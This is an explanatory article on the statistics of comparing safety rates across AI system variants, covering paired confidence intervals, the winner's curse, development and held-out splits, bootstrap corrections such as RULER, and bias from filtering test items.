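# Checking safety differences between experimental arms on held-out data

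## What are the arms, the items and the two splits?

A safety evaluation of an AI system usually gives the system a fixed set of test prompts and counts how often its responses are harmful or otherwise unwanted. Researchers often run the same test on several versions of one system, such as a chatbot under different standing instructions, to find the version that behaves best or worst. A held-out check remeasures the difference they found, using prompts that played no part in finding it, to see how much of the difference remains. The practice has no settled name, and descriptions of it are scattered across papers on AI evaluation and on the statistics of medical studies.

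### A safety comparison

Each version being compared is an *arm*, a term from clinical trials. Arms may differ in their system prompt (the developer's instructions, placed before the user's message), their training, or their scaffold (the program that controls what text a language model receives and what happens to its output). One arm is the baseline. An *item* is one test prompt or scenario, and every arm receives every item. A *judge* then labels each response safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, a simple rule that reads the letter of a multiple-choice answer, or another language model with written criteria.

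An arm's *unsafe rate* is the share of its responses that the judge labels unsafe. Its *per-arm effect* is that rate minus the baseline's, in percentage points. If an arm's unsafe rate is 11% and the baseline's is 15%, the arm's effect is −4 points. A negative effect means the arm is safer than the baseline.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) makes such a comparison, with scaffolds as the arms. Six language models answered 2,617 items from four benchmarks, which test for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds, and refusing the right requests. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained. The paper reports safe rates; the table converts them to unsafe rates, which reverses the sign of each effect.

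| Arm | What happens to an item | Unsafe rate | Per-arm effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call (baseline) | The model answers once | 24.1% | – |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and may call simple tools | 24.9% | +0.8 |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | 25.0% | +0.8 |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the item into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the answers | 31.4% | +7.3 |

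(The effects come from unrounded rates, hence +0.8 and not +0.9 for the multi-agent arm.)

An effect like map-reduce's +7.3 reflects the whole arm, including how the researcher built and scored it. Most of the items were multiple-choice questions, and the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options before passing on the sub-questions. When Gringras put the options back on 200 items, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of the safety they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none. So a good part of the effect may reflect the missing options more than a less safe model. The effect also depends on the judge. A language model labelled the responses on the refusal benchmark, and Gringras found that a cruder judge that looks for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

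### The paired difference and its interval

Since all arms answer the same items, an evaluator can compare them item by item. Let aᵢ be 1 if the judge labels the arm's response to item i unsafe and 0 if not, and let bᵢ be the same for the baseline. With n items,

> dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ
>
> D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n
>
> SE = s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the dᵢ
>
> 95% interval: from D − 1.96 × SE to D + 1.96 × SE

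With one response per item, dᵢ is −1 if the arm is safe and the baseline unsafe, +1 if the arm is unsafe and the baseline safe, and 0 if the labels agree. D is the per-arm effect, written as a proportion. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives these formulas and assumes that the items are a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. Under that assumption, the standard error, SE, is the typical distance between D and the difference over the whole population. It grows when the arms disagree on more items and shrinks as the number of items rises.

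Suppose the baseline gives 30 unsafe responses to 200 items. A new system prompt turns 14 of those 30 safe but makes 6 other responses unsafe, which leaves 22. D is −8/200, or −4 points. The standard error is 2.2 points and the interval runs from −8.4 to +0.4, so these results are compatible with a large improvement or none.

An evaluator who treated the two arms as if they had answered different items would get a standard error of 3.4 points from the same responses, and an interval from −10.6 to +2.6. Pairing helps because a hard item tends to be hard for every arm, and subtracting within each item removes that shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to exams, where a ten-point lead means more when both candidates sat the same paper than when one of them sat last year's. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the interval for ReAct's effect of +0.8 runs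 from +0.2 to +1.2 with pairing, but from −0.2 to +1.7 without it, which includes zero. That study has four arms, but it compares each scaffold with the baseline as a pair. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to comparing several models at once.

Chance affects such a comparison in two ways. The evaluator might have drawn different items, and the model might have given a different response to the same item, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Wang measured both effects over many benchmarks and found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the responses usually contributes more than the draw of items. Averaging several responses per item would therefore narrow the interval considerably. With one response per item, the standard error above includes both effects but does not show how much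 each contributes.

The "95%" means that if evaluators repeatedly drew fresh items and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. With few items, the formula's intervals contain it less often. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), nominal 95% intervals for a single model's score on 100 items contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paired formula also fails when no item changes label, because the standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if there were no uncertainty. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), a protocol for testing changes to a program that looks for software vulnerabilities, avoids this by putting exact bounds on the gains and the losses separately.

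Whichever formula the evaluator uses, the 95% holds only for an arm they named before seeing the results. If they run eight arms and then compute the interval for the one that looks safest, they use the same responses to choose the arm and to estimate its safety. The chosen arm will then look safer on average than it is, a bias known as the winner's curse.

### The two-split procedure

The remedy is to choose on one set of items and estimate on another. Stensrud (2026), in *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations*, describes it for medical researchers who work from existing patient records and often revise their question after looking at the data. He traces the idea back at least to Cox, who in 1975 suggested using a random part of the data to form hypotheses and the rest to test them. Stensrud calls the two parts the "specification sample" and the "emulation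 sample", while *Planning for gold* (2024) uses "planning sample" and "analysis sample". For a comparison of arms, we can call them the *development split* and the *held-out split*.

Researchers first divide the items at random, before anyone has results for them. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), a study of language models that set their own computing time, used 20,250 questions for development and sealed another 8,517. The study's records include a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed list, which makes any later change detectable. The study also had 5,870 questions whose results were already known, and its protocol barred using them to make any choice. Under the protocol in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, the software blocks any run that accesses held-out items during development.

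On the development split, the evaluator can do anything, including trying arms, dropping ambiguous items, rewriting the judge's criteria, and looking for the largest effect. Stensrud points out that the later confidence interval keeps its 95% coverage even if the estimated effects drove the choice of what to test, because it comes from other data. But an evaluator who chooses the outcome with the largest effect may get a valid estimate of something that isn't useful to know.

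Then the evaluator writes down which arm goes forward, how to measure its effect and which test to apply. The measure includes details that look trivial, such as how to count responses with no readable answer. The scaffold study had some of these, and Gringras computed the effects both with them counted as unsafe and with them left out. For Gemini 3 Pro on the multiple-choice items, ReAct's effect was +1.6 points under one rule and −0.6 under the other. Anyone free to pick the rule after seeing both figures could report that ReAct made the model either less safe or safer.

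After that, researchers run the held-out items once each under the chosen arm and the baseline. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), on teaching models when to withhold an answer, gives an unusually open account of how this went in practice. Its analysis plan predated the main final-test experiments but was not registered externally. Each completed final run evaluated its test set once, but earlier code checks had read four items from the final-test and calibration data. An early version had also reported pilot results on another test split, so the researchers reclassified that split as validation data.

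The baseline can be run on the held-out data before the search for a better arm begins. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which searched for better prompts for a judge of clinical notes, did this, so its final comparison needed only one run of the candidate. This does no harm as long as nobody uses the baseline figures to steer the search, because nobody can tell from a baseline score alone which candidate will beat it. The last step is to report the results from both splits, which the paper does side by side. Readers need both because the held-out figure is the estimate, and the gap between it and the development figure gives a rough idea, subject to chance, of how much the selection inflated the arm's development score.

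Gringras used no held-out split. This matters little for the three pooled effects in the table, because Gringras publicly registered those comparisons before collecting data, but it matters more for the results on individual models. Of the study's 69 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold, Gringras highlights two in the abstract, both on the benchmark for agreeing with the user. Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's measured safety by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The registration covered a general test of whether models react differently to scaffolds, but Gringras evidently chose which two models to quote after seeing the results. Differences that large on about 500 items are unlikely to be chance alone, but their exact values were not measured a second time. According to its own registration, a follow-up experiment on the wording of the scaffolds' instructions was meant to use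 fresh items. All 600 of its items came from the main study instead, and Gringras presents its results as descriptive only.

### Checking a difference, not a predictor

A more familiar use of held-out data in machine learning is to test whether something fitted to one set of examples works on new ones. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) uses it this way. Its method uses about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to estimate a direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful from benign requests. It then uses that direction to repair models that have lost some of their safety training. The paper scores the repaired models on the remaining 40% of the prompts. A poor score there would suggest that the direction had captured peculiarities of the prompts used to find it.

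A comparison of arms may involve no fitting. If the arms are eight ready-made system prompts, for example, running the development split doesn't change the kind of responses the model gives to the held-out items. The evaluator uses the development results to choose which of the eight differences to report, then tests that difference on the held-out split.

Researchers also have to run the baseline on the held-out items, because the chosen arm's score alone proves little. *The Safety Operator* (2026), a study of safety instructions in system prompts, measured how often attacks succeeded under one unchanged short instruction, and got 15.6% on its evaluation split and 13.8% on its test split. A new arm with no effect would have looked 1.8 points safer if its test score had been compared with the short instruction's evaluation score.

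The two splits also can't simply swap roles. Someone testing a predictor can fit on one half and score on the other, then swap the halves and average the scores. Someone comparing arms this way might select a different arm on each half, and the average would then mix the effects of two system prompts instead of measuring the effect of either one. Stensrud makes the same objection for medical studies, where each half could lead to a different research question.

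The two uses overlap when a developer has tuned an arm on the development items, for example by rewriting a system prompt until it handles them well. A smaller effect on the held-out items can then come from the tuning, the choice among arms, or both, and the held-out figure alone is not enough to tell which.

### An example with eight safety prompts

A developer has a chatbot with a 15% unsafe rate and eight candidate safety prompts to add to the system prompt. Counting the baseline, there are nine arms. The developer has 400 items and randomly assigns 200 to the development split and 200 to the held-out split. Each arm gives one response to each item it receives, and the labels for any two arms differ on one item in ten. Running all nine arms on the development split takes 1,800 responses. The developer picks the prompt with the lowest unsafe rate on that split, records the choice, the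 judge and the test, and then runs only that prompt and the baseline on the held-out split, which takes another 400 responses.

The numbers are invented but plausible. The baseline is close to the rates in *The Safety Operator*, which were 15.2% on the training split and the 15.6% and 13.8% already mentioned. Gringras found that the label changed in 14.8% of 46,354 paired comparisons between a scaffold and the direct call. Wang's rule of thumb is that the variance of a paired difference is about p(1 − p), where p is the score of one of the two models. At 15% this gives 0.1275. When the two arms have similar rates, the variance is also roughly the share of items whose label changes, so about 13%. Wang derived the rule from pairs of models on tests of ability. Arms that share one model and differ only in a system prompt should agree somewhat more often, so one in ten is a reasonable guess for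 the share of labels that change between them.

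## Why does the arm that looks safest usually look safer than it is?

Suppose that none of the eight safety prompts has any effect, so all nine arms have a true unsafe rate of 15%. Their measured rates on 200 development items will still differ by chance. The developer will choose the prompt with the lowest measured rate, although that rate is low only by chance. On fresh items, the chosen prompt will on average do no better than the others.

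In a real experiment, some of the prompts probably do help. But the developer can rank them only by their measured results, which combine true effect and luck, and a lucky prompt is more likely to come first than an equally good unlucky one. So on average, the winning prompt looks safer than it is. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the company that most overestimated the oil tended to win. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse.

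### Deriving the bias

Let Rₖ be the measured unsafe rate of arm k, rₖ its true rate, and εₖ the noise:

> Rₖ = rₖ + εₖ, where εₖ is zero on average

If the developer names an arm before seeing any results, the expected error in its measured rate is zero. Choosing the arm with the lowest measured rate changes this. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how companies pick the best version of a product from an experiment, give a general argument from Jensen's inequality. They pick the highest score. For the lowest unsafe rate the inequality turns round:

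> E[min Rₖ] ≤ min E[Rₖ] = min rₖ

If two equally safe arms are tested on separate items, the lower of their measured rates of unsafe behavior falls below the true rate about three times in four, because this happens whenever at least one of the two measurements is low by chance. Whatever the shape of the noise, the lower measured rate is on average no higher than the true rate.

To find the size of the bias, assume that K arms are equally safe and that their noise is normal, with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ between any two arms. The noise then splits into a part that all arms share and a part of each arm's own:

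> εₖ = σ√ρ × C + σ√(1 − ρ) × Zₖ

C and the Zₖ are independent standard normal variables. C is the same for every arm, as when an unusually hard set of items raises all the rates together. It has no influence on which arm wins, so it is still zero on average in the winner. The winner is the arm with the lowest Zₖ. If m is the expected maximum of K standard normals, the expected minimum is −m by symmetry, and so

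> E[ε of the chosen arm] = −σ√(1 − ρ) × m

The effect the developer reports is the chosen arm's rate minus the baseline's. Nobody chose the baseline for its result, so its noise averages zero and the effect has the same bias as the chosen arm's rate. The value of m is 0.56 for 2 arms, 1.42 for 8 and 1.87 for 20.

### The eight safety prompts

An arm with a 15% unsafe rate on 200 items has σ = √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or 2.52 points. If each arm had its own 200 items, ρ would be zero and the bias would be 2.52 × 1.42 = 3.6 points. On average, the winning prompt would appear to remove nearly a quarter of the unsafe responses even though it had no effect.

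The arms in the example share their items, which reduces the bias. The labels of any two arms differ on 10% of items, so the variance of their difference on one item is 0.10. That variance also equals 2 × 0.1275 × (1 − ρ), so ρ = 0.61. The noise specific to each arm, σ√(1 − ρ), is then 1.58 points, and the bias is 2.25 points. The evaluator can calculate this noise without ρ, because σ√(1 − ρ) equals √(q / 2n), where n is the number of items and q is the share of them on which two arms' labels differ.

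An ordinary confidence interval gives some protection, but less than its stated confidence level implies. The paired standard error is 2.2 points, so a typical winner's interval still includes zero. But the winning prompt's interval would lie entirely on the safe side of zero in about one experiment in eight, compared with one in forty for a useless prompt chosen in advance.

The table shows how many points safer the winner looks than it is, on average, when all arms are equally safe. The number of arms excludes the baseline.

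| Arms to choose from | m | 200 separate items per arm | 200 shared items | 800 shared items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of arms. Going from 8 prompts to 20 raises it by less than a third. The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at only about twice the standard deviation of the estimates, even with 30 options. Using more items reduces the bias, but halving it takes four times as many. Averaging several responses per item also helps because it lowers σ.

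Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, compared a fuller version of this calculation with real runs in which language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of items, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then measured the gains on 600 held-out items. Across the 72 rewrites accepted in a first round, the gain on the selection items exceeded the held-out gain by an average of 9.1 points with 16 selection items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The calculated values were 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The agreement was less close in individual settings. In one with 16 items, the excess was 12.9 points against a calculated 7.0, and in another it was 1.9 against 5.9, though each of these averages is based on only four to six rewrites.

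Hu and Tang's data also support the assumption that all pairs of arms are about equally correlated. If the current instruction were as correlated with each rewrite as the rewrites are with each other, noise specific to a rewrite would make up half the variance of its measured gain. Hu and Tang found that it made up between 44% and 60%.

### When the arms really differ

If one prompt is far safer than the rest, it will win whether or not its estimate is lucky, so picking the winner no longer selects for lucky estimates. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose estimates have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. When the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, it is still too high by 0.54, and the best option wins 73%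 of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the bias shrinks more slowly as the options move apart than its readers would have thought.

When the eight prompts are tested on the same items, each arm's own noise has a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. A gap of that size between arms would matter to many developers, but it isn't wide enough to remove the bias.

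Hu and Tang's formula covers arms whose true effects vary, with standard deviation s. Let e = σ√(1 − ρ). On average, the winner's measured lead over the average arm is m × √(s² + e²), and a share e² / (s² + e²) of that lead is noise. If the eight prompts' true effects have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the same as the noise, the winner leads by 3.2 points and half of that lead is real. If the true effects are twice as scattered, the lead is 5.0 points and only a fifth of it is noise. The noisy share disappears on a second measurement, which is an example of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases picked for extreme results to be less extreme when measured again.

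By the same formula, a large effect in a study of many near-identical arms deserves more suspicion than the same effect in a study of very different ones. Small changes of wording in a system prompt probably have similar true effects, so most of the spread in their measured effects is noise. The true effects of different training methods may vary more. The developer usually doesn't know s in advance, but can roughly estimate it by taking the spread of the measured effects and subtracting the spread expected from noise.

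### An inflated estimate and the wrong arm

Noise can make the developer choose an arm that isn't the safest, and it can make the chosen arm's estimate too favourable. These errors have different costs. Suppose the best prompt truly lowers the unsafe rate by 4 points. The developer instead picks one that lowers it by 3 and that had a measured effect of −6. Berman and colleagues distinguish three quantities here:

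- The estimate is 3 points too favourable for the prompt the developer chose (the "selective" winner's curse).
- It is 2 points more favourable than the truth about the best prompt (the "global" winner's curse).
- The developer loses 1 point by not using the best prompt (the *regret*).

The first always equals the second plus the third. When all the prompts are equally good, the regret is zero because no choice is wrong, but the estimate's bias is largest.

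*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026), a study of the rankings AI developers use to compare their models, simulated a case between these extremes. Two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% took a test of 500 tasks. The worse model came first in 43.4% of the simulated tests. Averaged over all the tests, the winner's true success rate was only about 0.2 points below the better model's, but its score was about 1.2 points above its own true rate. When the true gap between the models was 10 points, the expected error in the winner's score fell below 0.01 points.

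A held-out split corrects the estimate for the chosen arm, but it makes a wrong choice more likely, because the developer chooses on 200 items instead of all 400. Berman and colleagues found that if the only aim is to deploy the best arm, picking the top performer on all the data works best. So a developer who will deploy one of the eight prompts anyway, and doesn't need to know how well it works, has little reason to hold items back. The size of the effect matters to a developer who wants to publish it, or to decide whether the prompt is worth its drawbacks, such as refusing more harmless requests.

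### The arm that looks most dangerous

By the same argument, the prompt with the highest unsafe rate was probably unlucky and looks more dangerous than it is. With eight equally safe prompts and 200 shared items, the average exaggeration is again 2.25 points, so the best-looking and worst-looking prompts would be 4.5 points apart on average. A researcher who tests many scaffolds and reports the one that most reduces a model's safety needs a second measurement as much as a developer looking for the safest system prompt does.

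Xu and colleagues found this pattern in a real ranking of seven models on 50 airline customer-service tasks. They repeatedly ranked the models on a random half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. On average, the scores used for ranking were 4.4, 4.3 and 2.1 points too high for the top three models. The fourth-place score, in the middle of the ranking, was about right, and the fifth-place score was 2.0 points too low.

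Selection can also inflate an estimate when there is only one arm. Suppose a prompt truly lowers the unsafe rate by 2 points and the paired standard error is 2.2 points. If a researcher calls a reduction significant only when its 95% interval excludes zero, the measured reduction must exceed 4.4 points. This happens in about 14% of experiments, and the average measured reduction in those experiments is 5.5 points, nearly three times the true one. If researchers publish only the significant results, readers will see these exaggerated estimates.

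Accepting a change whenever it looks like an improvement has a similar result. Hu and Tang work out a case in which a candidate is truly worse than the current version by one standard error. It will look better about 16% of the time, and when it does, its estimate is too favourable by 1.53 standard errors on average. If the standard error is 2.2 points, a safety prompt that makes the chatbot 2.2 points less safe would, in those cases, appear to make it 1.2 points safer on average.

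### Why the held-out estimate is unbiased

Let S be all the results from the development split, A the arm that the developer chooses after seeing S, and d the true effect of that arm. Let H be the measured effect of A on the held-out split. The items in the two splits are independent draws from the same population. Then

> E[H − d | S] = 0, because once S is known, A is a fixed arm and the held-out items had no part in choosing it
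>
> E[H − d] = E[ E[H − d | S] ] = 0

The proof holds however the developer chose the arm, so the developer can use the development split in any way. The same reasoning applies to choosing items based on the development results, as long as the held-out items remain a fair sample of the population in question. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separation for prompts tuned on test items, and averages over many random splits.

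The first line is stronger than the second. *MUSE* (2025), on the design of experiments with several treatments, requires an estimate to be unbiased given which arm won. An estimate that satisfied only the second line could be too favourable whenever prompt 3 wins and too harsh whenever prompt 5 wins, with the errors cancelling on average. A developer about to deploy prompt 3 would then be relying on an estimate that is too favourable. Because the first line holds for every possible S, a held-out estimate has no such offsetting biases.

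But an unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. In the example, the held-out effect has a standard error of 2.2 points, the same as in development. If all eight prompts are useless, the winner's measured effect averages −2.25 points in development and zero on the held-out items. In about one experiment in five, the held-out effect would still look better than the development effect, but this wouldn't show that the selection introduced no bias.

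The proof also requires the developer to run only the chosen arm on the held-out split and to report the result whatever it is. A developer who ran all eight prompts on that split and reported the best would again be choosing and estimating on the same results. Xu and colleagues make this point about private tests that no model has been trained on. Keeping a test secret prevents models from being tuned to it, but ranking many models by their scores still favours those that scored well by luck.

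### Correcting a ranking with RULER

Two methods also account for the selection without a second set of items. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) shows how to draw valid statistical conclusions about the winner from the same data used to choose it. Xu and colleagues instead estimate the bias and subtract it from the score. Their method, RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), covers whole rankings of language models. It uses the *bootstrap*, which imitates drawing new data by drawing repeatedly from the data at hand.

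RULER starts from a table with a row for each of the N tasks and a column for each model. A computer draws m rows at random, with m smaller than N and the same row allowed more than once. It ranks the models on those rows and notes how far the top model's score there exceeds the same model's score on all N tasks. It does this thousands of times and averages the excess:

> adjustment = √(m / N) × average excess

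The factor √(m / N) is needed because scores on fewer tasks are noisier, which makes the bias larger. The corrected top score is the original top score minus the adjustment, and each of the other ranks has its own adjustment, calculated the same way. Each draw takes whole rows, so all the models in it are scored on the same tasks, which preserves the correlation between them.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw N rows, but this works badly when models are nearly tied. Two equally good models will usually have slightly different scores, and an ordinary bootstrap treats that gap as real. The model ahead then wins too many draws, which makes the estimated bias too small. If each draw has only m rows, with m smaller than N, the noise is large compared with the accidental gap, so the lead switches between the two models more as it would on new tests. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which is 268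 for a test of 500 tasks. They proved that as N grows, with m growing more slowly, the remaining bias becomes negligible compared with the original, provided the models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups.

Across 14 benchmarks of coding, customer service and general assistance, RULER's adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 points, on a benchmark of 988 user requests, to 3.86 points, on one with 50 instruction-following tasks and 81 models. It exceeded 1 point on seven of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, two systems shared first place with 79.2% in February 2026, and RULER lowered both to 78.3%. This 0.9-point adjustment is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025. RULER also put 13 of the 173 systems in a leading group whose order the test could not determine.

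Xu and colleagues tested the corrections by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. Each time, they ranked the models and calculated the adjustments on one half, then compared the scores with those on the other half. For the top model, the average error across the 14 benchmarks was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The 2.38-point error is larger than most of the adjustments above, partly because ranking models on half the tasks produces about 1.4 times as much bias as ranking them on all the tasks.

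The correction was uneven across benchmarks. On the 50 instruction-following tasks, the top score was 7.8 points too high before the correction and still 3.2 too high after it. On the airline tasks, RULER changed the error from +4.4 points to −1.6. These are the two smallest benchmarks, with only 25 tasks in each half.

The researchers also simulated 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores for each system. Their correction reduced the winner's average error from 1.41 points to 0.21, while an ordinary bootstrap reduced it only to 0.46. The typical size of the error (its root mean square) fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55, because removing a bias doesn't remove the noise in the individual scores.

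RULER can correct too much when the best model is well ahead. In the two-model simulation with a 10-point gap, it subtracted 0.18 points on average, although the true bias was below 0.01. The adjustment also depends on m, and smaller values made it larger on nearly every benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, it ranged from 1.1 to 1.9 points before the researchers averaged it over the tied leaders. They fixed their choice of m before looking at the results, and of the values they tried, it gave the smallest adjustment on all 14 benchmarks.

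None of these benchmarks measures safety, so their figures don't apply to a comparison of safety prompts, but the method can still be used because it needs only the label of every arm on every item. Xu and colleagues warn that it corrects only for chance in which tasks were sampled. If the developer rewrote the prompts repeatedly after looking at the same results, or left some arms out of the table, the adjustment would miss part of the bias.

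## What changes when the test items are chosen on the same results?

Besides choosing among arms, developers also choose test items based on their results. They keep only the items that the baseline failed, because testing a new safety prompt on items that were already safe seems wasteful. They keep only the items on which the arms differ, report the harm category that changed most, or leave out items that an arm did not answer. Any of these choices can distort the measured effect more than picking the best of eight prompts does, and a held-out split doesn't always correct the distortion.

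### Keeping the items that the baseline failed

Suppose a developer runs the baseline on 200 items, gets 30 unsafe responses, and tries a new system prompt on those 30 items only. Suppose also that the new prompt has no effect, so both arms have an unsafe rate of 15%. On the 30 items, the baseline's rate is 100% because the developer picked only items it had failed. The new arm's rate on those items depends on why the baseline failed them.

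If all 200 items are equally risky, the baseline failed those 30 by chance. The new arm then gives unsafe responses to 15% of them, so the useless prompt appears to lower the rate of unsafe responses by 85 percentage points.

Now suppose a tenth of the items carry an 80% risk. The rest must then carry a 7.8% risk to keep the average at 15%.

| Items | Number | Risk | Unsafe under the baseline | Of those, unsafe under the new arm |
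|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 20 | 80% | 16 | 12.8 |
| Other | 180 | 7.8% | 14 | 1.1 |
| All | 200 | 15% | 30 | 13.9 |

The new arm scores 13.9 out of 30, or about 46%, and appears to be 54 points safer than the baseline.

For the general value, let p be an item's risk, meaning the probability that a response to it is unsafe. It varies from item to item but is the same for both arms. If the two arms' responses to an item are independent given its risk, then

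> P(baseline unsafe) = E[p]
>
> P(both arms unsafe) = E[p × p] = E[p²]
>
> new arm's unsafe rate on the kept items = E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

The last form shows that the new arm's rate exceeds 15% only to the extent that items differ in risk. If every item's risk is either 0 or 1, E[p²] equals E[p] and the rate is 100%, so the filter does no harm. In the example with high-risk items, the baseline itself would also fall from 100% to 46%, through regression to the mean, if it answered the 30 items again. The developer runs only the new arm on the selected items, so they don't see that the baseline would fall too, and they credit the drop to the new prompt.

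The filter can even hide a harmful change. If every item carries a 15% risk and a new prompt doubles it, the new arm scores 30% on the kept items against the baseline's 100%, so it still looks 70 points safer. Keeping only the items that the baseline handled safely, as a developer might do to check that an update has broken nothing, makes the new arm look worse instead. An identical arm would then score 9.5% against the baseline's 0% in the example with high-risk items, and 15% if all items were equally risky.

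In real safety tests, the risk varies widely between prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. The unsafe rate was 7.50% with 5 responses per prompt and 7.54% in a separate run with 150. If every prompt had carried the same risk, practically all of them would have produced at least one unsafe response in 150 tries, but only 1,554 (27%) did. The formula implies that an identical arm would give unsafe responses at least about 27% of the time on the prompts that the model had failed once.

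But some prompts produce unsafe responses only some of the time. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe response in the short run, 790 produced at least one in the long run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 876 harmful prompts, repeating each under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. The judge's decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts.

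Tests of self-repair also use only tasks that the model has already failed. The model sees its failed attempt and tries again. Some retries succeed by chance, so the proper control is to let the model retry without seeing that attempt. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small coding models did better with these blind retries than with self-repair.

### When a held-out split doesn't help

The proof that a held-out estimate is unbiased assumes that the held-out responses were not used to choose what to measure. A developer can break this assumption while otherwise following the two-split procedure. Suppose they choose a prompt on the development split, run the baseline on 200 held-out items, keep the items it fails, and run the chosen prompt on those. The bias returns, even though the items are new and the developer wrote the rule down beforehand, because the same baseline responses both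 select the items and count in the comparison.

If the prompt is useless, the measured effect still averages −54 points on the held-out items, just as it would on development items filtered the same way. The two splits would agree closely, which would look like a successful check. Using more items would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The simplest remedy is to run both arms on every held-out item. A developer who wants to concentrate on difficult items can instead run the baseline once to select them, discard those responses, and then run both arms afresh on the selected items. In the example, both arms would then score 46% on average, correctly giving an effect of zero. This takes 260 responses (200 to select about 30 items, then 30 for each arm), compared with 400 for running both arms on every item.

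Even an unbiased estimate of the effect on difficult items doesn't give the effect on all items. If a prompt halves the risk of every item, for example, it lowers the unsafe rate by 23 points on the items kept but by only 7.5 points on the full set.

Fresh responses also don't make the filter fair to the baseline if the arms fail on different items. Suppose each arm has an 80% risk of failure on a tenth of the items and a 7.8% risk on the rest, but the high-risk items differ between arms. Both arms have an overall unsafe rate of 15%. On items that the baseline failed once, fresh runs would average 46% unsafe for the baseline and 12% for the other arm. The 35-point gap is real on those items, but it exists because the developer selected them using only the baseline's failures. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found a similar problem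 in language-understanding tests filtered to be hard for one model. The filtered tests could be unfairly hard for other models built on the same pretrained model, and could distort the ranking.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a comparison of this kind. One set of its jailbreak prompts came from attacker models told to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models refused these attacks less often than Astra did, which OpenAI says is expected, and it warns that their scores don't represent real traffic. Astra's lead on this set therefore reflects both its own robustness and the targeting of its predecessors. Astra also improved on a test whose attackers adapt to each model's answers, and the choice of prompts is a weaker explanation for that result.

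A model's measured rate of unsafe replies can be much higher on selected conversations than on ordinary ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an unsafe rate of 17.8% for harassment on a benchmark of difficult conversations built around cases that existing models handled badly. OpenAI also took a broadly representative sample of recent conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply for each. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might violate the harassment policy.

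When OpenAI had the old model rewrite its own replies in the same way, the rates differed from those of its original replies, so rewriting alone changes the measurement. A fair comparison uses new replies from both models. OpenAI did this for coding agents by having both models continue from the same points in past internal sessions. It also mentions a "cross-fit" filter in its tests of whether a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Cross-fitting generally means using one part of the data to select the items for scoring another part, then swapping the two parts' roles.

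### The SkillsBench reanalysis

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, measured regression to the mean in a real benchmark, SkillsBench, by holding out responses instead of items. SkillsBench tests whether coding agents do better with "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The score is the share of tasks passed, so a negative effect here means the skills made an agent worse.

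Zhang and Long grouped 7,554 public runs into 1,421 cells. Each cell covers one agent configuration on one task and has up to three runs with skills and three without. Skills raised the average score by 18.7 points, but the score fell in 169 cells. Other researchers had begun to use such losses to decide when an agent should not load its skills.

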